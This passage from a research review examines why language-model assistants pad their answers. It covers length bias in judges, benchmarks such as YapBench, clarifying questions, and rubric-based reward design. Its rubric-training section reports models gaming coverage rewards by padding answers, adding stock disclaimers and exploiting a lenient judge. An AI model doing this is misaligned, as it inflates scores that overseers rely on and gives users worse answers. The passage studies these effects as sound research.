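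All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, although the missing text was unusually easy to notice because an answer that stops partway through looks unfinished. The judges disagreed about padding. On a scale where +1 means always choosing the longer answer and −1 means always choosing the shorter, Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with so few pairs, these two scores may not reliably differ from zero. Some judges therefore seem to use length as a shortcut as well as valuing completeness.

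None of these studies varied how likely the user was to want an extra point. An experimenter could tell raters what share of people asking about soft-boiled eggs also want the time for a hard yolk, then have them choose an answer, with or without that time, for a randomly selected person from that group. If raters began to prefer the longer answer when the share passed 20%, that would imply they considered leaving out a wanted point four times as bad as including an unwanted one. Adding the same number of words without the extra point would test whether raters simply favored longer answers. Raters would have to choose for someone else, because if they voted according to their own needs, the majority would switch to the longer answer at 50% however they weighed the two errors.

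Data from medicine give mixed support to the idea that longer answers are more valuable. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote them. On one set of medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on a rubric. The higher rubric score might mean that longer answers covered more of what mattered, but judge models assigned it and may favour length. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers to clinical questions were also longer, but answers that won more often tended to do worse on the rubric's safety-critical items.

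People's preference for length also depends on whether they read or listen. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people who heard answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them. The words were the same, so the amount of information can't explain the difference. Listeners can't skip the excess or see at a glance how long an answer is.

The evidence that length is used as a shortcut for judging quality is strongest for reward models and some judge models. People seem to like detail but dislike padding when they see a concise version beside it. This pattern could reflect both a preference for useful information and a fear that something has been left out, but we can't tell from the existing experiments how much each contributes.

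### Taking length out of a leaderboard

An instruction about length can move a model a long way up or down the ranking in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for assistants, though researchers can adjust for this effect. For each of 805 instructions, a version of GPT-4 compares the assistant's answer with one from a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

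Their correction estimates how often an assistant would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression in which the probability of winning depends on the sum of terms for the assistant's quality, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off as the difference grows. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

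Suppose an assistant's quality term is −0.4, its answers are long enough to add 0.76, and the difficulty term is zero. The sum is 0.36, which gives a win rate of about 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is about 40%, so the assistant wins more than half its comparisons only because its answers are longer.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The Arena's users also tended to choose longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the new ranking is free of length bias.

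The correction treats any advantage from length as undesirable. If a longer answer wins because it mentions the cold water, the regression may remove some of the credit for mentioning it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that one would want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That may be reasonable for a leaderboard that developers can exploit by making their models wordier, but the correction can't show whether the extra words were worth reading.

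### Why a correlation doesn't reveal the cost ratio

A correlation between length and reward can even have the wrong sign. The four newer models that penalized verbose mathematics had positive correlations, from 0.27 to 0.47, on a broad set of prompts and answers. Some prompts call for longer answers, and answers to those prompts may also score higher. Length and score can then rise together across the whole set, even if the reward model doesn't favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. On another set of answers, Fein and colleagues found that the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 among answers to the same prompt.

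Comparing answers to the same prompt still isn't enough to determine how heavily raters penalize omission relative to excess, because their choices also depend on how long the answers are relative to what they need. Suppose again that raters judge by their own needs, which average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80. If they penalize omission and excess equally and compare answers of 138 and 238 words, they choose the longer one when they need more than 188 words, which happens 56% of the time. If they instead penalize omission four times as heavily as excess, and both answers are 30 words longer (168 and 268 words), the cutoff is still 188 words and they still choose the longer one 56% of the time.

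With other lengths, the data can suggest the opposite of the truth. Raters who penalize omission and excess equally choose a 200-word answer over a 100-word one 73% of the time. Raters who penalize omission four times as heavily as excess choose a 400-word answer over a 250-word one only 16% of the time. Someone who looked only at these choices would conclude that the first group feared omission and the second disliked long answers. To estimate the ratio of the penalties correctly, a researcher would also have to know how much the raters needed, which preference datasets rarely record.

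## Do assistants over-answer most when they are least sure what is wanted?

Padding should be heaviest on unclear requests if it comes from unequal penalties, but it should appear even on questions with one-word answers if it comes from a learned habit of writing long answers. Many models do pad their answers to such questions, so habit must explain part of the excess. It is much less clear whether uncertainty about what the user wants adds to it.

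### Prompts that need only a short answer

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that a very short reply can satisfy. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. They rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum. They then measured how many characters each model's reply ran beyond the minimal answer, and scored the model on each type of prompt by its median excess. The leaderboard has 76 entries, and some models appear both with and without extended reasoning.

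| Type of prompt | Example | Minimal answer | Excess of the median entry (characters) | Entries with most excess on this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or empty input | "..." | "Could you clarify your question?" | 190 | 16 |
| Simple fact | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" | 127 | 10 |
| One line of code | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | `wc -l file.txt` | 461 | 50 |

Unequal penalties alone would not predict this order, because requests for one line of code leave little doubt about the task. When asked for the Git command that shows the state of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, explained its output, printed an example and listed variations, including two pairs of equivalent options. Listing the same option twice can't fill in missing information, so this looks like habit.

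The excess on simple facts also suggests habit, though some of it is trivial. A model that writes "0°C" where "0" would do gets three characters of excess, and a full sentence gets a few dozen. But when asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a history from the contaminated dish to the Nobel Prize, then summarized it. The median excess on facts was 8.5 characters for GPT-5 and about 1,126 for Qwen-Plus with reasoning.

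The results for code are harder to interpret than they look because the user's expertise is unclear even though the task is clear, and a beginner may want the command explained. Answers to coding questions may also have varied more in length before preference training, in which case a learned preference for longer answers would add more words to them.

Vague inputs drew more excess than questions about simple facts in 48 of the 76 entries. This seems to fit unequal penalties, although many of these inputs are so vague that the inclusion rule would favour asking a short question over giving a long answer. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash mentioned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, a baseball player's shirt number and the code for an asterisk. If one person in a hundred who types "42" wants to hear about molybdenum,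 mentioning it makes sense only if leaving out something wanted is more than 99 times as bad as including something unwanted.

The measure also counts a helpful clarifying question as excess if it is longer than the minimal one. Some inputs in this group, such as "thanks", leave no real doubt about what the user wants.

Even so, a few strong models show roughly the pattern expected from unequal penalties. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median excess of 218 characters on vague inputs, 51 on facts and 23 on code, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also padded their answers to vague inputs most. These models seem to have mostly stopped padding answers to clear requests, and much of their remaining excess is in answers to unclear ones.

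Newer models do not pad less overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the least excess, averaging 23 characters across the three types. Among 57 models with known release dates, newer ones padded slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which could be chance. Within a family, stronger models sometimes pad less. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 97 characters of excess, compared with 285 for Sonnet 4.5 and 333 for Haiku 4.5.

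Those models all date from 2025 or earlier, but some later ones also write far more than experts do. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert answers to legal questions averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text in models' answers was headings, background and steps that nobody disputed. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words, so high accuracy did not require the longest answers.

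### Unsure of the facts or unsure of the user

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) is the best-known study linking padding to uncertainty. The researchers defined verbosity compensation as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information, even though the prompt asks for a concise one. They gave 14 models questions with answers of one to three words, told them to use a single phrase if possible, and counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

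Every model padded some answers. Llama 3 70B did so least often, in about 14% of cases, and GPT-4o averaged 29%. The 50% that the paper's abstract gives for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset, which asks about books and film scripts.

On four models, Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty, using either the probabilities a model gave its own words or the disagreement between repeated answers. In all four, uncertainty was higher when answers were longer. Verbose answers were also worse. Across all the models, the share of the correct answer's words that they contained was 12 percentage points lower on average, even though a longer answer has more chances to include them.

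But the uncertainty in this experiment was mostly about the facts, while the forecasting result concerns uncertainty about what the user needs. A model can have all the facts about boiling eggs and still be unsure how firm a yolk the user wants. The questions here were specific and the prompt fixed the style of the answer, but the models often lacked the answer itself.

Some of the padding still resembles a hedge. Asked what costumes some teenagers have to wear, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. Listing guesses raises the chance of including the right one. Other answers just repeated the question, which doesn't raise that chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when no informative first word stands out, a model picks a safe one and then has to keep writing to stay grammatical. That could happen even if raters penalized omission and excess equally.

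Common measures of a model's uncertainty are also poor guides to whether it understands the request. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that leaves out essential information. One of the last type asks which Indian language people speak in "that region" without naming the region. Models often picked a reading and answered confidently, so uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on clear questions the models got wrong. Scores rose when several answers were acceptable, although any of them would have satisfied the user.

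### Models that settle on one reading

The same experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether ambiguity lengthens answers. Each of the five models gave answers of about the same length to all three versions, which seems to contradict the prediction from unequal penalties. But the prompt required one short sentence containing only the answer, so the models had almost no room to pad. This instruction also discouraged clarifying questions. Three models never asked one, and the one that asked most often did so for 3.5% of the ambiguous questions.

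A model may also fail to cover several readings of a request because it has settled on one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write up to 25 programs for each coding task. Removing details from the tasks made the programs nearly three times as inconsistent on average, but on many tasks a model kept producing the same interpretation. An assistant that is almost certain of one reading has no reason to cover the others, however heavily raters punish omission, so users who meant something else get an answer that omits what they wanted.

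In other cases, models can identify the ambiguity but answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the question itself, models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers over admissions of uncertainty, but they did not test that explanation. The models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so their apparent awareness may partly reflect a tendency to say yes.

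### When asking beats padding

An assistant can ask a clarifying question instead of padding its answer, but the user then has to take another turn. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg without saying whether they want the yolk soft or hard. An answer loses four points if it leaves out the time they want and one point if it includes the time they don't.

| How likely each yolk is | Give only the likelier time | Give both times | Ask first |
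|---|---|---|---|
| 50% soft, 50% hard | 2.5 | 1 | Cost of a turn |
| 90% soft, 10% hard | 0.5 | 1 | Cost of a turn |

If the user is equally likely to want either yolk, asking is best only if it bothers them less than reading one unneeded cooking time. For eggs, it probably doesn't. But with twenty equally likely interpretations, covering them all would incur a 19-point penalty, and asking would be far better. Asking also makes more sense when each interpretation needs a long answer, or when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo.

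The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong guess, which is possible only when the user can see the error. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks only when the expected benefit of the reply, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the value of acting now, including the chance of a later correction. Asking always takes a turn, whereas a correction is needed only if the guess is wrong. If a correction takes one turn and fully repairs the omission, then in the 90% case asking is worthwhile only if the penalty per turn is less than about 0.11 points, compared with 0.5 when no correction is possible.

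On household tasks with simulated users, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. That was about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the extra reasoning went into improving the answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

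Standard ratings may discourage clarifying questions because the benefit of asking comes a turn later. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) suggests that raters who see only one turn may find a verbose attempt more helpful than a clarifying question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) therefore bases preferences on the answer the user eventually gets, and favors the direct answer when there is a tie.

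Rewards for asking can also carry unequal penalties. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that misses the relevant gap, so an assistant that is unsure whether to ask should lean towards asking. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a model trained with a different reward stayed selective, asking for clarification on 5.6% of questions in one trivia set and 9.4% in a set drawn from Natural Questions. The second figure may be too low, since Su and Cardie cite earlier work that found several plausible answers to more than half of the questions in Natural Questions.

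People often like assistants to ask them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two assistants. Participants rated the one that sought more context as more helpful and better tailored to them. That assistant also showed its best answer so far in a side panel, so users could see an answer while it was still asking questions.

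Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. People who first answered two clarifying questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. If raters react the same way, training could reward asking questions even when the answer that follows is wrong.

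An assistant can also cover several readings of a request without the usual clutter. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings, each with its own answer. The reward favours recall when a request is ambiguous and precision when it is clear, which encourages the model to add alternatives only where users might need them.

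### What an experiment would have to vary

A decisive experiment would change how likely the user is to want an extra point and keep the rest of the prompt the same. It could tell an assistant that 5%, 30% or 60% of people who ask about soft-boiled eggs also want the time for a hard yolk. Separately, it would vary whether the model knows the facts and whether it may ask the user a question. The prompts should set no limit on length, and the starting model's answers should vary in length by the same amount in each condition.

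The researchers would then train one copy of the model with equal penalties and another with omission penalized four times as heavily as excess. If the trained models reflect these penalties, the second copy should add the hard-yolk time at 30% and 60%, and the first only at 60%. A general habit of writing longer answers would add words even at 5%, so the researchers would have to record the content of the added text as well as its length.

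## What happens when a reward counts only what is missing?

Training with rubrics comes close to an experiment nobody has run, in which two copies of an assistant are trained with different penalties and then asked the same question. When people supply the labels, a researcher has to infer how heavily they penalize omission and excess. The penalties in a rubric are written down, so a researcher can change them and train the model again.

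### A reward with no penalty for excess

The basic reward is a weighted sum, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Written as a formula, this coverage reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

A reward that counts only what is missing measures recall, with some items counting more than others. On the egg rubric's three presence-based criteria, worth five, four and two points, "About six minutes" earns 5/11, or 0.45. The two-sentence reply and the long reply both earn 1. Cutting the nine extra items from the long reply, or adding nine more, would leave its reward at 1.

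If the egg rubric gives one point for avoiding unrelated advice, the two-sentence reply earns 12/12 and the long one 11/12. But the judge gives only a yes or a no, so the first unrelated tip lowers the score by a point and any further ones don't change it.

During training, the policy normally sees the user's question but not the rubric, so it has to guess the criteria, much as the newspaper seller has to guess demand. If excess carries no penalty, the inclusion threshold *b*/(*a* + *b*) is zero, and the answer should include every point that has any chance of matching a criterion. Given the ten candidate points from the forecasting example, the best policy would include all ten, plus any others it could generate that might match.

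A model scores much higher when it can see the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI report that an untrained model earned about 25% of the available reward on medical questions, and 75% when its instructions included the criteria. Training the model without showing it the criteria never raised its score above 38% in the same run. The gap is partly because many criteria contain the answer, such as what happens to blood plasma in pregnancy.

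### Answers that nearly tripled in length

Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the rubric criteria in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them in others. Three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results.

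The researchers used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for 500 of the prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. The absence-based examples they print are about false content, such as incorrect medical statements or invented eligibility rules, so a true but useless sentence would not violate them.

In the medical run with the stronger judge, average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model's score on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer such as "see a doctor" to almost any medical answer without learning more about medicine. The score on criteria that require a specific fact rose less, from 21.1% to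 33.7%.

The three evaluating models then compared answers from before and after training. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when not given it. Without the rubric, they also rated the trained model on seven-point scales 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

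Decision theory predicts higher recall and lower precision when excess is barely penalized. However, Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-based criteria and length as correlational. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, longer ones met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), while absence-based criteria showed no such relation. Length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would have been correlated even if neither affected the other. A causal test would need another training run with a more balanced reward.

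Medical answers also grew more under the weaker judge, to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the stronger one. The weaker judge wrongly credited about 10% of criteria, twice as many as the stronger judge. It often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or implied a claim without stating it. With such a lenient judge, a vague mention of a topic is more likely to earn credit, which may explain some of the extra length.

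Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on health rubrics averaged 364 tokens per answer, down from 683 before training. Another version, trained on human-written rubrics, averaged 425. The reason these answers were short is unclear, and *Health-SCORE* warns that short answers can still exploit a rubric.

### Charging for every useless sentence

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison by using the same starting model and the same collection of medical rubrics, but adding precision to the reward. To measure precision, a judge model splits an answer into units of about one sentence, ignoring greetings and headings, and checks whether each unit is necessary and correct.

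Each criterion has one credit, which the units that address it share equally. A unit that helps with several criteria gets credit from each. The judge sets a threshold for the answer, and units with credit below it count as unnecessary. A unit is correct only if all its factual claims are. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

Suppose an answer about boiling eggs has five sentences. One gives the time, one the starting point, two recommend cold water, and one gives the protein content. Their credits are 1, 1, ½, ½ and 0. If the threshold is 0.75, only the first two sentences count as necessary, because each cold-water sentence makes the other redundant, and precision is 40%. Deleting one cold-water sentence gives the other full credit and raises precision to 75%. If the threshold were 0.5, both cold-water sentences would count as necessary and the repetition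 would not lower precision, so the score depends heavily on which threshold the judge chooses.

The researchers checked this method on 40 answers containing 723 units. They deleted the units that the method had marked unnecessary and measured recall again. Recall hardly fell until they had removed about 40% of the text. When they instead asked a judge directly which units were necessary, deleting the others lowered recall from the start.

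The reward combines precision and recall into one score. The table compares it with several coverage rewards. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Characters per answer | Win rate, medical test | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
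| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, absence-based criteria given more weight | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Coverage, new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to the paper's abstract, win rates rose from 10.6% to 68.0% and from 22.1% to 74.1%. The starting figures are for the strongest coverage method, and the increase over plain coverage is larger. Answers were 2.6 times shorter than under plain coverage, while recall fell by only about three percentage points.

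The coverage reward might have produced even longer answers if the researchers hadn't capped them at about 2,000 tokens during training, which is roughly 9,000 characters of English. In one answer they print, the model signs off with "Stay well!", repeats its allergy advice, signs off again and starts once more. Repetition can't supply a missing fact, but this reward doesn't penalize it, and it may give the judge another chance to find a criterion satisfied.

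Giving absence-based criteria more weight barely changed the answers. One likely reason is that these criteria are few and specific, so most padding breaks none of them. One of the general criteria did cover padding, by requiring every part of the answer to be needed. But a judge that must answer yes or no will fail an answer with one useless sentence just as it fails an answer with fifty. The training algorithm compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, so if every answer the policy samples fails, the criterion gives none of them an advantage, whatever its weight. The precision score, by contrast, rewards the removal of even one useless sentence.

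Hiding parts of the rubric wouldn't supply the missing penalty either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't score well with a fixed template. This may well discourage templates, but if the selection is random, the average penalty for a useless sentence stays as small as it was before.

### Choosing the cost ratio

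The combined score is F-beta, a weighted harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

F = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*).

This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL anchor. To see what it does, count the points in an answer. Let *T* be the number of wanted points included, *O* the number of omissions and *E* the number of excess points. The formula then becomes

F = (1 + β²) × *T* / ((1 + β²) × *T* + β² × *O* + *E*).

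Choosing β sets the weight of omissions relative to excess points, since each omission counts β² times as much in the formula. With β = 1, the two errors count equally, and with β = 2, an omission counts four times as much.

If we treat expected counts as actual counts in the ten-point example, the four-point answer has a higher F1 score than the eight-point answer (0.74 against 0.69). Under F2, the eight-point answer scores higher (0.83 against 0.71). Penalty ratios of 1 and 4 produced the same preferences earlier.

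The match isn't exact because an extra point changes both the numerator and the denominator of F-beta. Adding a point raises the score only if the chance that the user wants it is greater than F/(1 + β²). For the four-point answer under F1, that threshold is 0.74/2, or 37%. The fifth point has a 40% chance, so including it raises the score very slightly. Equal penalties in the earlier sense would have left it out.

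The threshold also falls when the model performs poorly. In the medical test, the model trained with β = 1 had an average F1 score of only 0.375. If criteria and sentences corresponded one to one, which they do only roughly, a sentence would be worth adding whenever it had more than a 19% chance of being needed. The threshold would be the same if an omission were penalized about four times as heavily as an excess. A developer who picks β = 1 for a weak model may therefore believe that the two errors carry equal penalties when the reward still encourages padding.

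Ryu and colleagues trained the model with three values of β. The last row of the table repeats the result for the plain coverage reward, because F-beta approaches recall as β grows.

| Reward | Weight of an omission relative to excess | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| F1.25 | 1.6 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| F2 | 4 | 35.5% | 43.6% |
| Coverage | Excess has no penalty | 35.7% | 25.5% |

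Precision falls at every step, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than any correlation between length and reward, because the first three rows share a starting model, prompts, rubrics and judge, and differ only in the penalty ratio. The last step is weaker evidence because the coverage reward also drops the check on factual correctness. Each row reports one result, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

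Recall stops rising after F1.25. The forecasting model predicts that an assistant with a higher cost ratio will accept more excess to reduce omissions, but here the additional excess does not seem to have reduced them. The assistant may have had nothing useful left to add.

The experiment shows that penalizing excess less, relative to omission, can produce more of it. It doesn't test whether the effect is largest when the user's needs are unclear. Testing that would require comparing questions where the model could easily guess the rubric with questions where it could not.

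### Shorter answers that were no better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that limiting length did not help, which suggests that useless text is not the whole problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, they then measured coverage of each question's own rubric and "appropriateness", the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

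Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers then halved the maximum length of an answer during training. Answers became 42% shorter, at about 6,800 characters, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. They conclude that length is not the underlying cause.

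They blame the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points. To test this before any training, they edited the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to a medical answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
| Name another item without discussing it | +7.3 |
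| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Under this reward, adding extra material raised the score, perhaps because the judge counted it towards criteria that it only loosely matched. Omissions also lowered the score much less than the name "coverage" suggests. The key advice is one criterion among about thirty, so a model that leaves it out can more than recover the loss by naming one extra item. A reward that counts only what is missing can therefore still produce a serious omission if it doesn't weight items by importance.

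The researchers also tried sorting the criteria into a few groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Grouping increases the penalty for some omissions, which could encourage padding, but it also makes isolated fragments less valuable. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each, and the model has a 20% chance of meeting each of the first two. Under a weighted sum, meeting the third earns one point. Under grouping, meeting the third earns all three points only if the answer also meets the first two, which happens 4% of the time, so the average gain is 0.12 points.

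Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole checklist raised it to 36.7, and the researchers' method, which rewrites each group and states what would make an answer fail it, raised it to 36.8. Answers under these three methods still averaged about 10,000 characters but scored higher than the 6,800-character answers from the capped run, so length alone evidently doesn't determine appropriateness.

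The capped run doesn't rule out excess as a cause of the damage, though. A cap limits how much a model can write, but useless sentences within the limit still carry no penalty. The best policy under a cap is to fill the available space with whatever earns the most credit per word, which may be the easy items rather than the important ones. The capped answers were also more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the increase from 3,000 to 6,800 characters may already have caused most of the damage.

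The study's other results don't rule out that possibility. Among the 4-billion-parameter medical models trained with rubric rewards, all those that kept appropriateness above 45 wrote responses averaging fewer than 5,000 characters. These models were also trained with a KL anchor, and the researchers argue that a strong anchor preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning. With the strongest anchor, coverage under the ordinary rubric reward rose only from 26.6 to 28.4.

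Changing the weights failed here too. Appropriateness was 25.3 after the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and deducted points for needless tests. Adding a single criterion, which carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, raised appropriateness to 34.2 without reducing coverage. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It worked mostly as a crude penalty on added text, since the judge marked it unmet much more often after the researchers added rubric terms to an answer, but only slightly more often after they deleted the key sentence.

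The ordinary rubric reward raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and professional writing, but lowered it by about 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue. The researchers don't know why writing was different, but people who ask for a story may want more text than people who ask about a fever.

### Small models and model judges

The finding that trained answers are worse depends on judge models, which can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers from before and after training, without seeing a rubric. Where each judge had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 90.3% of the time. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, so the judges seem to have penalized omission and excess in very different proportions. In medicine, both favoured the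 untrained model, choosing it 65.7% and 93.6% of the time respectively.

A judge's instructions can matter just as much. Ryu and colleagues took their main judging prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues. Under this prompt, the judge is supposed to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. One of their less successful rewards produced answers of about 6,700 characters, which beat the untrained model's answers 20.7% of the time under this prompt and 88.6% of the time under another. Their best reward did well under both prompts, but they didn't report results for plain coverage under the second.

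Judges that overlook missing facts could also score the untrained model's short answers too highly. They rated the longer answers as more complete, so they detected some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

Comparisons with human judgment are reassuring only about individual criteria. On HealthBench's physician criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on criteria about how complex a response should be, where the scores were 0.45 and 0.57. None of the three training studies asked patients or doctors which whole answer they would rather receive.

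The models in the main comparisons had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. A small model that tries to include more information is likely to make more mistakes, which count against it when a judge compares whole answers. A stronger model might add the same number of sentences and get most of them right. Its answers would still contain excess, but they might lose less often. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which exploited a weak judge's errors at a similar rate, but did not repeat the comparison of whole answers with them.

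For larger models, the incentive to write longer answers is better documented than its effect in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated that 500 extra characters add 2.99 points to a HealthBench score out of 100, and 3.92 points on the benchmark's hardest questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found a similar increase with its own rubrics, about 2.9 points per 500 characters.

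These slopes are large enough to change which model looks better. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and scored 64.2 on HealthBench, while GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313 characters and scored 58.4. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.5 led by 56.5 to 50.9.

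## When should a model answer, and when should it say it does not know?

An assistant that isn't sure how long to boil an ostrich egg can guess or say it doesn't know, and either choice may be a mistake.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the assistant's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns on average

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

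This beats the zero points for abstaining when

*q* > λ / (1 + λ).

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input. The rule applies the inclusion threshold to a whole answer. The table shows what an assistant with a 60% chance of being right should do under the rule.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Threshold | Average score for answering | Better choice |
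|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 | Abstain |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can't lower the assistant's score, so it should always guess. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *q*. An assistant that puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60% will answer even at λ = 4, and will lose a point on average each time.

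### Tests that reward guessing

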